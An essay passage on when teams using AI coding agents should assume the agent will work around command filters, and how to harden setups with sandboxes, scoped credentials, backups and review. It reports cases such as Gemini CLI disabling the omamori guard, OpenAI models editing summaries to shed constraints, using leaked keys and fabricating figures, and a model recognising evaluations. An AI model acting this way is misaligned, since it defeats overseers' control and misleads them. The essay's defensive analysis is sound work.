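Defenders of these filters compare them with what people would otherwise do. When Anthropic presented auto mode, it described sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs network or host access breaks the isolation. Bypassing all checks takes no effort and offers no protection, and many users were doing it. *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* argues that auto mode isn't entirely safe but is a lot safer than skipping permissions, and that clicking yes without thinking wasn't safe either.

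The company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing checks entirely. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included a denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier works. False alarms could account for nearly all of those sessions. At the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its own employees' sessions, a session with 25 harmless tool calls has a 1 − 0.996²⁵ ≈ 10% chance of at least one denial. The filter's measured miss rate is therefore better evidence for it than how often it denies a call.

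That case is strong for accidents. Suppose a share x of sessions had a careful reviewer who caught 95% of accidents, and nobody checked the rest. Relative to no review at all, average harm was then 1 − 0.95x, compared with 0.17 if every session moves to auto mode. The move reduces accidents unless x is above 87%. If the move also doubles the number of unsupervised actions, that threshold falls to 69%. Given how people respond to permission prompts, it is hard to believe that so many sessions had careful reviewers. The default probably reduces accidents overall but increases them for the careful minority, who would do better to keep reviewing.

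The defense is weaker for agents that read untrusted text and can reach valuable secrets, because much of the harm in those cases comes from attackers. It also depends on the documentation describing the filter accurately. The documentation for dcg and CC Safety Net states their main limits. Sailthru's *Leash* lists commands that the tool blocks, much as other filters do, but describes the tool as something that "sandboxes" agents. A user who takes that word in its usual sense may decide that a container is unnecessary.

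Even an accurate label may not help users decide what to do. The warning "does not guarantee safety" is true of every safeguard, so it gives users no reason to keep any particular one. A more useful label would name the safeguard that the filter doesn't replace, for example: "This tool catches common accidental deletions. Keep the agent in a container if it reads web pages or can reach passwords."

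## Deciding what evidence should trigger a stricter threat model

A filter's accident-only label, even if accurate, goes out of date when the model behind the agent changes. A team that relies on the accident-only assumption therefore needs to decide what evidence would make it give up the assumption, preferably before anything goes wrong. After an incident, people will be tempted to call it a fluke or decisive depending on whether they already supported the filter.

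A trigger is evidence that a team has agreed in advance would justify adopting a stricter threat model. Under that model, the team expects the agent to adapt to the filter.

### What a model could do and what it tends to do

A capability trigger depends on what a model could do if it tried, and a propensity trigger on what it tends to do. The chance that an agent evades the filter in any one session combines the two:

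P(evasion) = P(the agent tries) × P(it succeeds if it tries)

Testers can measure a model's ability to get past a safeguard before anything has gone wrong, by instructing it to try in a disposable environment and counting how often it succeeds. Developers' safety policies largely take this approach. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies call for evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities, typically before deployment, during training and again after deployment.

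A failed capability test can also support an argument that a model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a safety case based on inability, in which a model that fails tests of those two abilities very likely couldn't scheme successfully in deployment. The argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model's goals. Once a model passes the tests, the argument no longer applies and the developer needs a different one.

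The drawback of a capability trigger is that it fires for models that would never misuse the ability. For a short denylist, it has in effect already fired. Chen and Lin found gaps in at least 69% of public denylists for every operation they examined, and a current coding agent would probably find another command if asked. A team that used this test alone would have to drop the accident-only assumption today and would learn nothing new from testing the next model. The test is more informative for a classifier or a sandbox, which a model may or may not be able to defeat.

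Propensity triggers produce fewer alarms of this kind, because they fire only when a model has done something. But they can fire too late. If the first noticed evasion deletes the production database and its backups, the trigger will have worked as designed without preventing the loss. And if the model hides its evasions or behaves well only during tests, the trigger may never fire.

Evidence about capability and evidence about propensity can diverge widely, as they do for Google's newest model. Google writes in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the capability level for stealth and situational awareness. But Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that the model is less likely than its predecessors to push ahead with tasks it can't do. A trigger based on capability would therefore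 be close to firing for Argon, even though a propensity trigger based on overreach would be further from firing than it was for earlier models.

Mowshowitz also finds that the model recognizes evaluations much more often. He quotes a line in which Argon decides against hijacking a compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable software) because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision was right, but the reason might not apply on a developer's laptop, where no one is studying the model for publication.

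### Six kinds of evidence

Most of the candidate triggers below concern an agent's propensities, because a builder can watch its behavior more easily than run a full capability evaluation. A revised risk rating can reflect evidence about propensity or capability.

| Evidence | Where a team would find it | Likely false alarms | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workarounds after refusals | Full session transcripts | Safer alternatives that resemble the refused command; steps the user approved | An agent whose first command already passes, so that no refusal occurs |
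| Changes to the agent's own permissions | A history of the settings, stored where the agent can't write | Software updates; changes the user asked for | A second agent started with looser settings |
| Misleading reports | Closing messages compared with tool calls | Details the agent forgot or left out for brevity | Truthful reports of harmful workarounds |
| Different conduct when unobserved | Matched sessions that differ only in what the agent is told about monitoring | An agent that takes "nobody is watching" as permission to work alone | An agent that doesn't believe what it is told |
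| A developer's revised risk rating | Risk reports and system cards | A change that concerns other harms, or only the developer's confidence | Harm too small for the rating to cover; events after its cutoff date |
| Incidents with the same model elsewhere | Developers' disclosures and news reports | Tests with the usual safeguards switched off | Incidents that developers disclose late or never |

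A workaround after a refusal is the easiest evidence to interpret. One confirmed case refutes the independence claim for that agent in at least one setting, though it reveals little about the agent's intent.

Permission changes are easy to detect but can be misread easily, as when Claude Code accidentally removes dcg from its own settings file. If every such change set off the trigger, the team would soon start ignoring it. A better trigger would require that the change loosens a limit, that nobody asked for it, and that the agent then does something the old settings would have stopped.

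Misleading reports from a model have become a more plausible trigger for a stricter threat model since September 2026, when OpenAI published six cases of unintended behavior. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, an unreleased model edited the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing. GPT-5.6 Sol also altered summaries during training to hide mistakes or misaligned behavior from users. In another case, a model that couldn't find some earnings figures searched for exposed access keys, used them without authorization, and then made the figures up.

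A team can check for omissions with little effort by comparing a sample of the agent's closing messages with the commands it ran. OpenAI warned that its six reports don't show how often such incidents happen, so the team would have to measure its own normal rate of omissions before it could tell when the rate had risen.

To test whether the agent behaves differently when unobserved, the team could tell it in half of its sessions that a person will review the log and in the other half that nobody will. If the workaround rate is 2% with review and 6% without, the team would need about 372 sessions in each group, each containing a refusal, according to the formula used earlier for the experiment on refusal messages. Few small teams will collect that many, so this evidence will more often come from developers and outside testers.

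A team can easily collect reports of incidents elsewhere, but they often arrive late. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the September disclosures included one case from October 2025 and another from April 2026, so the public learned of them about eleven and five months later. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened. By then, a team may have replaced the model. OpenAI's new disclosure procedure should shorten the delay because it lets the company publish a case before it has finished investigating or fixed the behavior.

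If a team adopted a stricter threat model whenever any one of the six signals appeared, false alarms would often trigger the change. If each signal has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, in a month and about 97% over a year. The team would almost certainly adopt the stricter model within a year even if the agent behaved perfectly. It could instead act on a single strong signal, such as a confirmed and unrequested loosening of permissions, but require weaker signals to occur together.

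### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose a team reads 1,000 sessions and finds no evasion. If the true rate is p and the sessions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce one 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The team can therefore exclude, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. If its agents run 10,000 sessions a month, the record is compatible with up to about 30 evasions a month.

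For small rates, this limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of clean sessions. Lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean sessions. Many teams will never read that many transcripts, so a claim that an agent "never" evades the filter usually goes well beyond the team's evidence.

The 0.3% limit also holds only if the 1,000 sessions are representative and the reviewers notice every evasion. If only 50 sessions contained a refusal, only those 50 provide evidence of what the agent does after one, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8% per refusal. If the reviewers recognize 30% of evasions, the limit per session rises to about 1%. Sessions in which the model suspects a test provide little evidence about sessions in which it doesn't, and a thousand runs of one task provide less evidence than a thousand runs of varied tasks.

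Finding one evasion among the 1,000 sessions would raise the upper limit on the evasion rate only from 0.30% to 0.47%. That barely changes the estimated frequency, but the evasion matters more to a team whose filter assumes that the rate is zero.

### From evidence to a decision

The 0.3% is a share of sessions. The team has to judge separately the probability that the model is evasive, meaning that it deliberately gets past the filter and would do so again. A team could be certain that a model is evasive and still expect it to evade the filter in only one session in a thousand.

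Suppose the team puts this probability at 1%. It then finds a session in which the agent got around a refusal and left that out of its closing message. The team guesses that a deliberately evasive model would omit the workaround 60% of the time and a merely overeager one 10% of the time, so the omission is six times likelier under deliberate evasion. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.01 × 6) / (0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 5.7%

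The evidence points fairly strongly toward evasion, but evasion is still unlikely because the team initially gave it a low probability. A second omission would raise the probability to about 27% if it were independent of the first. But if the agent software asks for very short closing messages, both omissions could have the same innocent cause, and the second would then add almost no evidence of evasion.

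The factor of six is the least certain number in the calculation. If a reviewer thinks overeager agents fail to report workarounds 30% of the time, the factor is two and the result is 2%. If the agent reports the workaround, the factor may be below one, since an agent that meant to evade the filter would have less reason to mention it.

A clean record also lowers the probability that the model is evasive. If an evasive model would visibly evade in one session in a thousand, it would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 sessions without visibly evading. A clean record of that length therefore lowers the team's estimate from 1% to about 0.4%.

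Whether 5.7% is enough depends on what is at stake. Suppose stricter measures cost $10,000 a month, and an evasive model would cause an expected loss of $2 million a month, which the measures would halve. They save $1 million a month if the model is evasive and nothing if it isn't, so they pay for themselves when

p × 0.5 × $2,000,000 > $10,000

that is, when p is above 1%. Before the misleading message, the team was exactly at that threshold. At 5.7%, the measures save an expected $57,000 a month. For a team with less to lose, the same evidence might not justify them.

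| Expected monthly loss if the model is evasive | Probability at which a $10,000 measure that halves it breaks even |
|---|---|
| $2,000,000 | 1% |
| $350,000 | 5.7% |
| $200,000 | 10% |
| $20,000 | 100% |

A team in the last row shouldn't buy the measures for this purpose even if it knows the model is evasive. It could look for cheaper ones or keep the agent away from anything valuable.

The formula leaves out the savings from ordinary accidents, some of which stricter measures would also prevent for almost everyone. If preventing accidents saves $4,000 a month, preventing evasion has to save only the other $6,000, and the threshold in the first row falls to 0.6%. If preventing accidents saves $10,000 a month, the team should adopt the measures whatever it believes about the model. The formula also assumes the company can survive any loss. A company that couldn't survive one large loss would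 have reason to act at a lower probability.

In *How will we update about scheming?*, Greenblatt (2025) put the chance that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete would be scheming at about 25%. He then asked how much he should expect evidence to change that estimate by various points in the future. The estimate concerns systems far more capable than the coding agents of the time, so it isn't suitable for a team to use for its own agent.

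His question is useful at any level of capability, because a consistent forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose good news would lower the 25% to 10% and bad news would raise it to 60% (invented figures). Then the chance of bad news must be 30%, since 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%. Someone who thinks bad news is much less likely than 30% should already hold a probability below 25%.

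A team can use the same exercise to test a trigger before adopting it. The team writes down its current probability, its decision threshold, and the probability it would hold after each plausible result. If no result would take the probability past the threshold, the trigger can never fire, and collecting the evidence is a waste of effort. If every result would leave the probability above the threshold, the team already has enough reason to adopt the stricter threat model and should do so now.

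### Rules that developers have written for themselves

Google DeepMind's rule was at first triggered by capability alone. To address the risk that an autonomous system would deliberately undermine human control, the company's February 2025 approach was to check for a baseline level of instrumental reasoning, roughly the ability to work out which intermediate steps would serve a goal (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the September version of its framework, Google DeepMind still called the approach exploratory and intended the levels only as illustrations. It set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, so a model could have reached a level without the framework specifying how the company should respond.

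The current version, from April 2026, replaces the separate instrumental reasoning levels with the level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a capability test shows that a model has reached that level, Google DeepMind can accept the risk of deploying it if safeguards have reduced the potential harm enough, or if the company judges from the evidence that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that serious harm would require.

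That order makes sense, because capability is easier to measure early and a capable model may be well behaved. But a model reaches this level partly by being good at working out the details of its situation, so its good behavior in tests is weakest as evidence at the point where the framework lets the company rely on it. A builder who copies the rule should probably require evidence from real sessions before clearing a model this way.

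For its more serious critical levels, Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds that a model should cross before it reaches the level itself. If the company finds that a model has crossed a threshold but is still far from the level and poses an acceptable risk, it may move the threshold. This can be reasonable, since early thresholds are partly guesswork, but it can also allow the company to move a trigger whenever it becomes inconvenient. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability. A small team has the same weakness, and could at least require someone other than the filter's owner to approve any change to a trigger.

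OpenAI has relied more on incidents. In August 2026 it paused some of its training for two weeks after its models' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI based the scope of its new monitoring on capability. The monitoring covered all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools once it judged that Astra might have those abilities.

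Filter builders could copy the rule that OpenAI's monitoring uses for doubtful cases. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Most small teams instead change nothing after a strange log entry until somebody proves that it matters, and often nobody has time to do that.

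On September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company treats full safety cases as a goal to work toward, and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new abilities bring new complexity.

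OpenAI's training safety guidelines include several triggers for pausing or blocking a run. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. OpenAI must also have a plan to pause every affected run as soon as a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, adds that developers should track whether models recognize tests and should set thresholds that block a run from going ahead, but it gives no figures for those thresholds.

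Before approval, someone else on the team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the people running the training have to answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. These checks help because, with any trigger, the people who decide whether it has fired usually want the work to continue.

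The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment, so a builder can't use them to decide when to distrust a finished model. But a builder can still adopt the practice of listing the claims that safety depends on. For a command filter, these are the claims about intent, independence and familiarity, and each needs to be listed with the evidence that would contradict it. A confirmed workaround would contradict the independence claim, and a dangerous command that no rule anticipated would contradict the familiarity claim. The intent claim has no equally clear test, so the probabilities are mainly useful for that claim.

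### How one incident changed omamori

omamori, a command guard for macOS, shows what a trigger can look like when nobody has written one down. Its developer, yotta, in *An AI Disabled Its Own Safety Guard*, describes the original aim as modest. When an AI coding tool tried to delete a directory, omamori would move the files to the Trash. Before a hard reset in git, it would save the uncommitted changes. yotta chose the default rules from the accidents that people most often reported online, and left commands that a person typed at the terminal alone. This was an accident-only threat model in everything but name.

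omamori worked as intended in tests with Claude Code, Codex and the coding tool Cursor. Then yotta tried it with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Without any instruction on how to do so, the agent found omamori's own off switch, turned off the protection rules and ran the destructive command.

yotta responded by adopting three new assumptions: agents will run destructive commands, they will try to disable the guard, and no guard can prevent everything, so its developer should disclose what it misses. omamori now refuses requests to switch off, uninstall or reset its protection when they come from an AI tool it recognizes. In Claude Code, it also blocks direct edits to its settings. If the settings are damaged, the default rules apply, so breaking the file doesn't remove the protection. yotta publishes the known gaps and maintains a set of tests that covers both what omamori blocks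 and what it can't.

One incident is very weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. yotta doesn't give the number of test sessions, but if there had been 20, a single case would be compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 25%. The incident still justified the redesign, because the old design worked only if agents left the guard alone, and one of the four had not. Protecting the guard also inconveniences users very little, since an agent seldom has a good reason to switch it off. For anyone with work worth protecting, that makes the change justified even at rates far below 1%.

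yotta's explanation is that, for an AI, removing an obstacle is a rational way to complete a task. That fits other cases of overeager behavior, although one session can't establish it. The published account doesn't include the agent's reasoning, so a reader can't tell whether it understood that omamori was there to protect the user or took it for a setting that was in the way.

The redesign also handles the observed failure better than the general problem of agents working around the filter. omamori still recognizes destructive commands from a list, and yotta's published gaps show that an agent looking for another route could find one. Gemini CLI, the agent that prompted the change, has less protection than the three tools that behaved well. It gets only the simpler of omamori's two layers, and yotta doesn't test omamori with Gemini CLI from end to end. A team that changes its threat model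 after an incident should check that the new measures would have stopped it, and then ask which other claims the incident has made doubtful.

### Assuming adaptation from the start

Some designers adopt a stricter threat model without waiting for a trigger. Google DeepMind plans for the possibility that its internal agents don't share their operators' goals, and treats them much like employees who might work against the company. OpenAI takes a similar position for training. It writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring during training and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

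Timing is the main reason to adopt a stricter threat model for a command filter before a workaround appears in a team's own logs. Developers disclose incidents months late, a team can't rule out rare evasions from its own logs, and a model that hides its behavior leaves little evidence when it is most needed. Developers and testers have also already documented workarounds by several models, some with working safeguards in place, so a team that insists on seeing one in its own logs is ignoring existing evidence.

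The main evidence on the other side comes from Google DeepMind, which analyzed a million coding tasks and found that most of the flagged problems came from overzealous agents, not malicious ones, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*. This is a good argument against assuming malice, but a much weaker one against assuming that agents will adapt when a command is blocked, because an overzealous agent is exactly the kind to look for another route.

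A better objection is that stricter measures can be expensive and disruptive. OpenAI's stricter standards for research environments caused significant expense and delay, and its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. An individual developer is more likely to face interruptions. If strict measures block too much ordinary work, the developer may remove them, or the agent may attempt more workarounds. An accident-only filter may well be enough for a hobby project with a recent backup.

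A developer that assumes an agent will adapt to its filter must still decide how much adaptation to expect. An agent that retries once with a similar command calls for weaker safeguards than one that studies the filter and plans around it, and no safeguard would withstand an agent with unlimited skill. For this reason, Google DeepMind uses capability milestones as triggers, such as a model being able to conceal its reasoning or carry out a major attack, and strengthens its safeguards as models improve.

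The two parts of the stricter threat model should therefore be treated differently. Adaptation after a refusal is well enough documented that a builder should assume it now for any agent that can reach something its owner would mind losing. The evidence for deliberate concealment and hidden goals is much weaker, so for those it makes sense to agree on triggers, estimate the probabilities and compare them with the stakes, especially if the extra measures are burdensome.

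A team that starts with strict limits also needs evidence for relaxing them. Google DeepMind grants its agents permissions step by step, based on their past behavior. But an agent that has never had a permission can't show how it would use it. A thousand clean sessions without access to the production database reveal little about sessions with access. The team would have to add one permission at a time and restart the count of clean sessions after each. At 100 sessions a week, it takes ten weeks of clean sessions to rule out an evasion rate above 0.3% for a single new permission, and the developer may well have released a new model by then.

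## What to change once the accident-only assumption is dropped

A team that expects its agent to adapt can keep the same command filter, which still catches ordinary mistakes and suggests safer commands. But the team should stop relying on the filter to recognize every dangerous command, and should set up the agent's environment so that a missed one can do only limited damage.

If an agent proposes N dangerous commands a year, the filter misses a share m of them, and each missed command costs L on average, the expected yearly loss is

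N × m × L

A better filter lowers m, the share of harmful actions it misses, while isolation and backups lower L, the loss from each missed action. Suppose the agent attempts 10 harmful actions a year (N) and each missed one costs $50,000. Both figures are invented, but m is 17%, as in Anthropic's test on overeager actions. The expected loss is $85,000 a year, and it rises to $500,000 if the agent learns to get everything past the filter. If isolation and backups reduce L to $500, the expected loss is $850 a year when the filter works as measured and $5,000 when it fails completely. The filter still saves up to $4,150 a year, which is a good return on a free tool, but the team can survive without it.

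OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the Codex documentation, describes the same change, in which the user relies on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions.

### The sandbox and its exceptions

A sandbox doesn't depend on the familiarity claim, because the operating system checks what a running command accesses and doesn't have to recognize the command. It doesn't depend on the independence claim either, because a second command with the same forbidden effect is blocked by the same limit. That limit also applies to an agent that intends harm, though the agent can still misuse anything inside the sandbox.

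Codex turns its sandbox on by default and lets commands write only to the project and temporary directories. In Claude Code, the user has to turn the sandbox on. According to Anthropic's announcement of the feature, it then covers each shell command and any script or program that the command starts. That closes one of dcg's documented gaps. But Claude Code's file editor runs outside the sandbox, as do hooks and MCP servers (programs that connect the agent to other services). To isolate those too, a team has to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

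The two products combine protections of different kinds:

| Protection | What makes the decision | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| File limits on shell commands | Operating system | Off until someone enables the sandbox | On |
| Network limits on shell commands | Operating system, with a proxy that checks host names if configured or built in | Part of the same sandbox | Network off |
| Rules for particular commands | Text pattern | Optional | Optional |
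| Review of actions in the user's place | Model | Auto mode, the usual default | Auto-review, optional |

A model can also decide whether a command may run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may request to rerun it outside, and in auto mode the classifier approves or denies the request. If an existing rule allows the command, the retry runs without review. A team that no longer trusts the classifier to catch everything should use Anthropic's setting that disables these retries, because a classifier mistake could otherwise let a harmful command run outside the sandbox.

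The team should also check what happens when the sandbox fails. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if a required component is missing, although a setting makes it exit instead. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex's Linux and Windows sandboxes used to allow access to paths they couldn't evaluate, but have denied it since version 0.150.0.

The main drawback of sandboxing is maintenance. Anthropic noted when it introduced auto mode that each new capability needs configuring and that network or host access breaks the isolation. Its current documentation gives many examples, including that Docker doesn't work inside the sandbox and that most database drivers can't connect even to an approved host. The usual fix is to exclude those commands from the sandbox, but they then run with the user's full access. If an excluded command runs a script in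 the project, the agent can edit the script first.

For routine work, the drawback may be smaller than this suggests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted somebody with a prompt, and answering them at 15 seconds each would take three hours. Some users avoid the prompts by switching to full access or writing very broad rules. A sizable minority at OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`. A looser sandbox protects users more if they would keep switching off a stricter one.

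Even a well-configured sandbox leaves the project files exposed and can have weaknesses. A virtual machine isolates the agent more strongly because it has its own kernel, but somebody has to set it up and maintain it.

### Credentials and the network

Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing much more than reading. By default, a sandboxed command can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords, and Anthropic supplies no list of credentials to protect. A sandboxed agent could still find a forgotten production key, like the one the PocketOS agent used.

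Both companies offer ways to keep secrets from the agent:

- Claude Code can block a credential file or show commands a placeholder. For a masked credential, a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value into requests to approved hosts.
- Anthropic's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine, as Anthropic describes in its comparison of isolated environments.
- Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs software, then removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.
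- Codex can also deny commands access to matching files, such as those ending in `.env`, through the permission profiles in OpenAI's *Permissions*, which are still in beta.

Hiding a credential prevents an agent from copying it, but the agent can still use a masked token to delete a repository if the token has that permission. The agent therefore needs its own account with only the permissions its task requires. If a database account can only read, the database will reject a command to drop a table, however the agent words it. For actions the account can't perform, this protection doesn't depend on any of the three claims. The agent can still do any harm that its remaining permissions allow, such as using a read-only account to read every customer's address.

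Somebody has to create and renew these accounts and work out which permissions each task needs. If the permissions are too tight, the agent will hit more access errors. GPT-5.6 Sol often looked for ways around such errors, so the agent needs a simple way to report a missing permission.

Network limits matter most when an agent's harmful commands are no longer accidents, for example because planted instructions have redirected it. An attacker can't use stolen data until it leaves the machine. Codex gives local commands no network access by default. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy that checks each host name against a list of approved hosts, which starts empty.

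For its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) allows the hosts it expects, blocks some others and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones. This is practical when people are at their desks but less so overnight, when the team must either list every host in advance or let a model approve new ones. Claude Code lets a model approve them in auto mode. Claude names the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them with the command. A strict setting instead limits commands to the hosts listed in advance.

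An approved host can still receive data it shouldn't. Anthropic warns about approving broad domains such as `github.com`, where many people besides the user can store files. By default, the proxy also doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Network limits on shell commands don't apply to Claude Code's own web tools, and the files Claude reads go to the model provider with or without a sandbox.

### Backups, settings and logs

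Backups work even after every other measure has failed, regardless of why the agent destroyed something or which command it used. But the agent must not be able to alter or delete them, as the one at PocketOS did. Keeping backups in a separate account, with credentials the agent can't read, would prevent that.

If a team makes a backup every T hours and harm is equally likely at any time, it loses T/2 hours of work on average, or 12 hours with daily backups and half an hour with hourly ones. The team also has to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice the harm. If an agent corrupts a table and nobody notices for 30 days, backups that expire after 14 days will contain only the corrupted version. Backups require storage and time to practice restoring them, though teams often skip the practice, and they can't undo a data leak.

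Codex makes the `.git` directory read-only inside its sandbox, so a sandboxed command can't rewrite the project's history. It can still delete uncommitted edits. OpenAI recommends frequent commits so that users can roll back in small steps. A copy of the repository on another machine is safer, provided the agent's account can't force changes onto it.

The team also has to protect the safeguards' own settings. This addresses the independence claim directly, because an agent that adapts to a filter may try to switch it off, as Gemini CLI did with omamori. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing the files that hold its permissions and hooks, and a user can exempt one of these files only by turning off all file isolation. This would stop a sandboxed command from removing dcg's entry, but not the accidental removals dcg's documentation describes, which Claude Code itself makes from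 outside the sandbox.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes requirements that administrators can set and users can't override, such as a ban on running Codex without a sandbox. But if Codex can't download the requirements from OpenAI's service and has no valid saved copy, it continues without them. An administrator who depends on them should also install a requirements file on each machine.

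These requirements can include command rules, which are still text patterns even when an administrator enforces them. One of OpenAI's examples forbids `rm` and recommends `git clean -fd`, which also deletes files that git isn't tracking. Though only a sample, the rule shows that a mandatory denylist can still be incomplete.

Logs let a team check whether its three claims still hold, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit them. They don't prevent harm themselves. Codex normally keeps its session records on the user's machine and can send events to an outside collector, but this export is off by default. Switching off the network can also block the export, so the team has to allow connections to that one destination. The logs may contain source code and other private material, so the team has to secure the collector too.

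### A person for irreversible actions

Human approval can catch harm that the other measures permit, but only if the reviewer understands the action and is paying attention. Attention fades with repeated prompts, as it did for Anthropic's paid testers, so a team should request approval only for actions it can't undo, such as deleting customer data or emailing every customer. Each request should state the action's effect in plain words.

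A model can take over reviewing most of the other requests. In OpenAI's sample, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user. In a separate test, the reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, because it sees only requests to leave the sandbox and a harmful request may look harmless. OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that if too many routine actions need review, the user should fix the boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

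The products' own rules for when to involve a person have gaps. Codex always asks before a connected tool performs a destructive action, but only if the tool's maker has labeled the action destructive. Under its former "untrusted" policy, Codex also asked about commands that changed something, even if the sandbox allowed them. Vaughan reports that OpenAI retired that policy in August 2026. Under the recommended replacement, Codex asks only before the agent goes beyond the sandbox, so a team that wants a person to check particular commands inside the sandbox has to write pattern rules.

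It is more reliable to give the agent an account that can't perform the irreversible action, and have a person perform it from a different account. If the agent then tries the action without asking, the attempt fails. The agent does have to wait for the person, especially at night, and the person may still approve a bad request.

### A disposable test environment

Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix failing tests in an open-source project. The agent works in a fresh container with a copy of the public code, invented test data and no network access apart from the model provider. It runs as an ordinary user with no access to the host's files. When it finishes, the developer reads its changes, copies them out and deletes the container.

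An accident-only filter may be enough here. If one session in 100 ends in a destructive mistake and takes 30 minutes to redo, such mistakes waste an average of 18 seconds per session. A filter that stops 83% of them saves about 15 of those seconds, and one that caused many false alarms would probably waste more time than it saved. The developer might reasonably do without a filter. Anthropic accepts even a mode that skips permission prompts if all of Claude Code runs in a suitable container.

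Keeping secrets out of the agent's environment is harder than it sounds, because the agent usually needs a credential to reach its model. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials. The developer should use a credential with a low spending limit and revoke it afterwards. If the code were private, it would also be a secret, and network limits would matter more.

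The agent's changes also leave the container, and a flaw in them can later do harm on a real system. Neither the filter nor the container checks for such flaws, so the developer has to review the changes as carefully as a stranger's contribution.

### An unattended agent with production credentials

Suppose a company has an agent maintain its billing service overnight. The agent reads error reports, repairs failed jobs and changes the database structure when necessary. It has the production database password, and dcg and auto mode check its commands.

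Neither filter is enough. Customers can influence the text in error reports, so the claim about intent is already doubtful. When a job fails, the agent has a reason to try other ways to finish it after a refusal, and a database change may look like any other maintenance script. A single missed command could destroy or expose every customer's records while nobody is awake to notice.

Adding Claude Code's command sandbox wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic considers the sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended runs, and it calls the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". The database driver probably wouldn't connect from inside the sandbox, and if the maintenance script were excluded from it, the agent could edit the script and run it with full access.

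A safer design takes the production password away from the agent. The whole agent runs in a virtual machine and tests its repairs on a copy of the database with invented customer records. It can reach only that copy, the model provider and a place to submit its changes. In the morning an engineer reviews each change, and a separate deployment system applies it with a credential the agent never receives. The company keeps backups and logs in accounts that the agent can't reach.

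This can delay each repair by up to a night, and it takes the engineer's time. Ten minutes a day over 240 working days is 40 hours a year, or $4,000 at $100 an hour. If a bad change would cost $200,000 and the review always caught it, the review would pay for itself once the yearly chance of such a change exceeded 2%. If the engineer caught only 17% of bad changes, about the share Anthropic's testers caught early in a session, the chance would have to exceed 4,000 / (0.17 × 200,000), or about 12%. The company could catch more bad changes by having the deployment system reject any change that deletes data unless a second engineer approves it.

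Some repairs may be too urgent to wait. The company could give the agent an account that can restart failed jobs but can't change records or the database structure. A restart can still do harm, for instance by charging a customer twice, so the company should first make sure that repeating a job is safe. If it can't, it needs an engineer on call.
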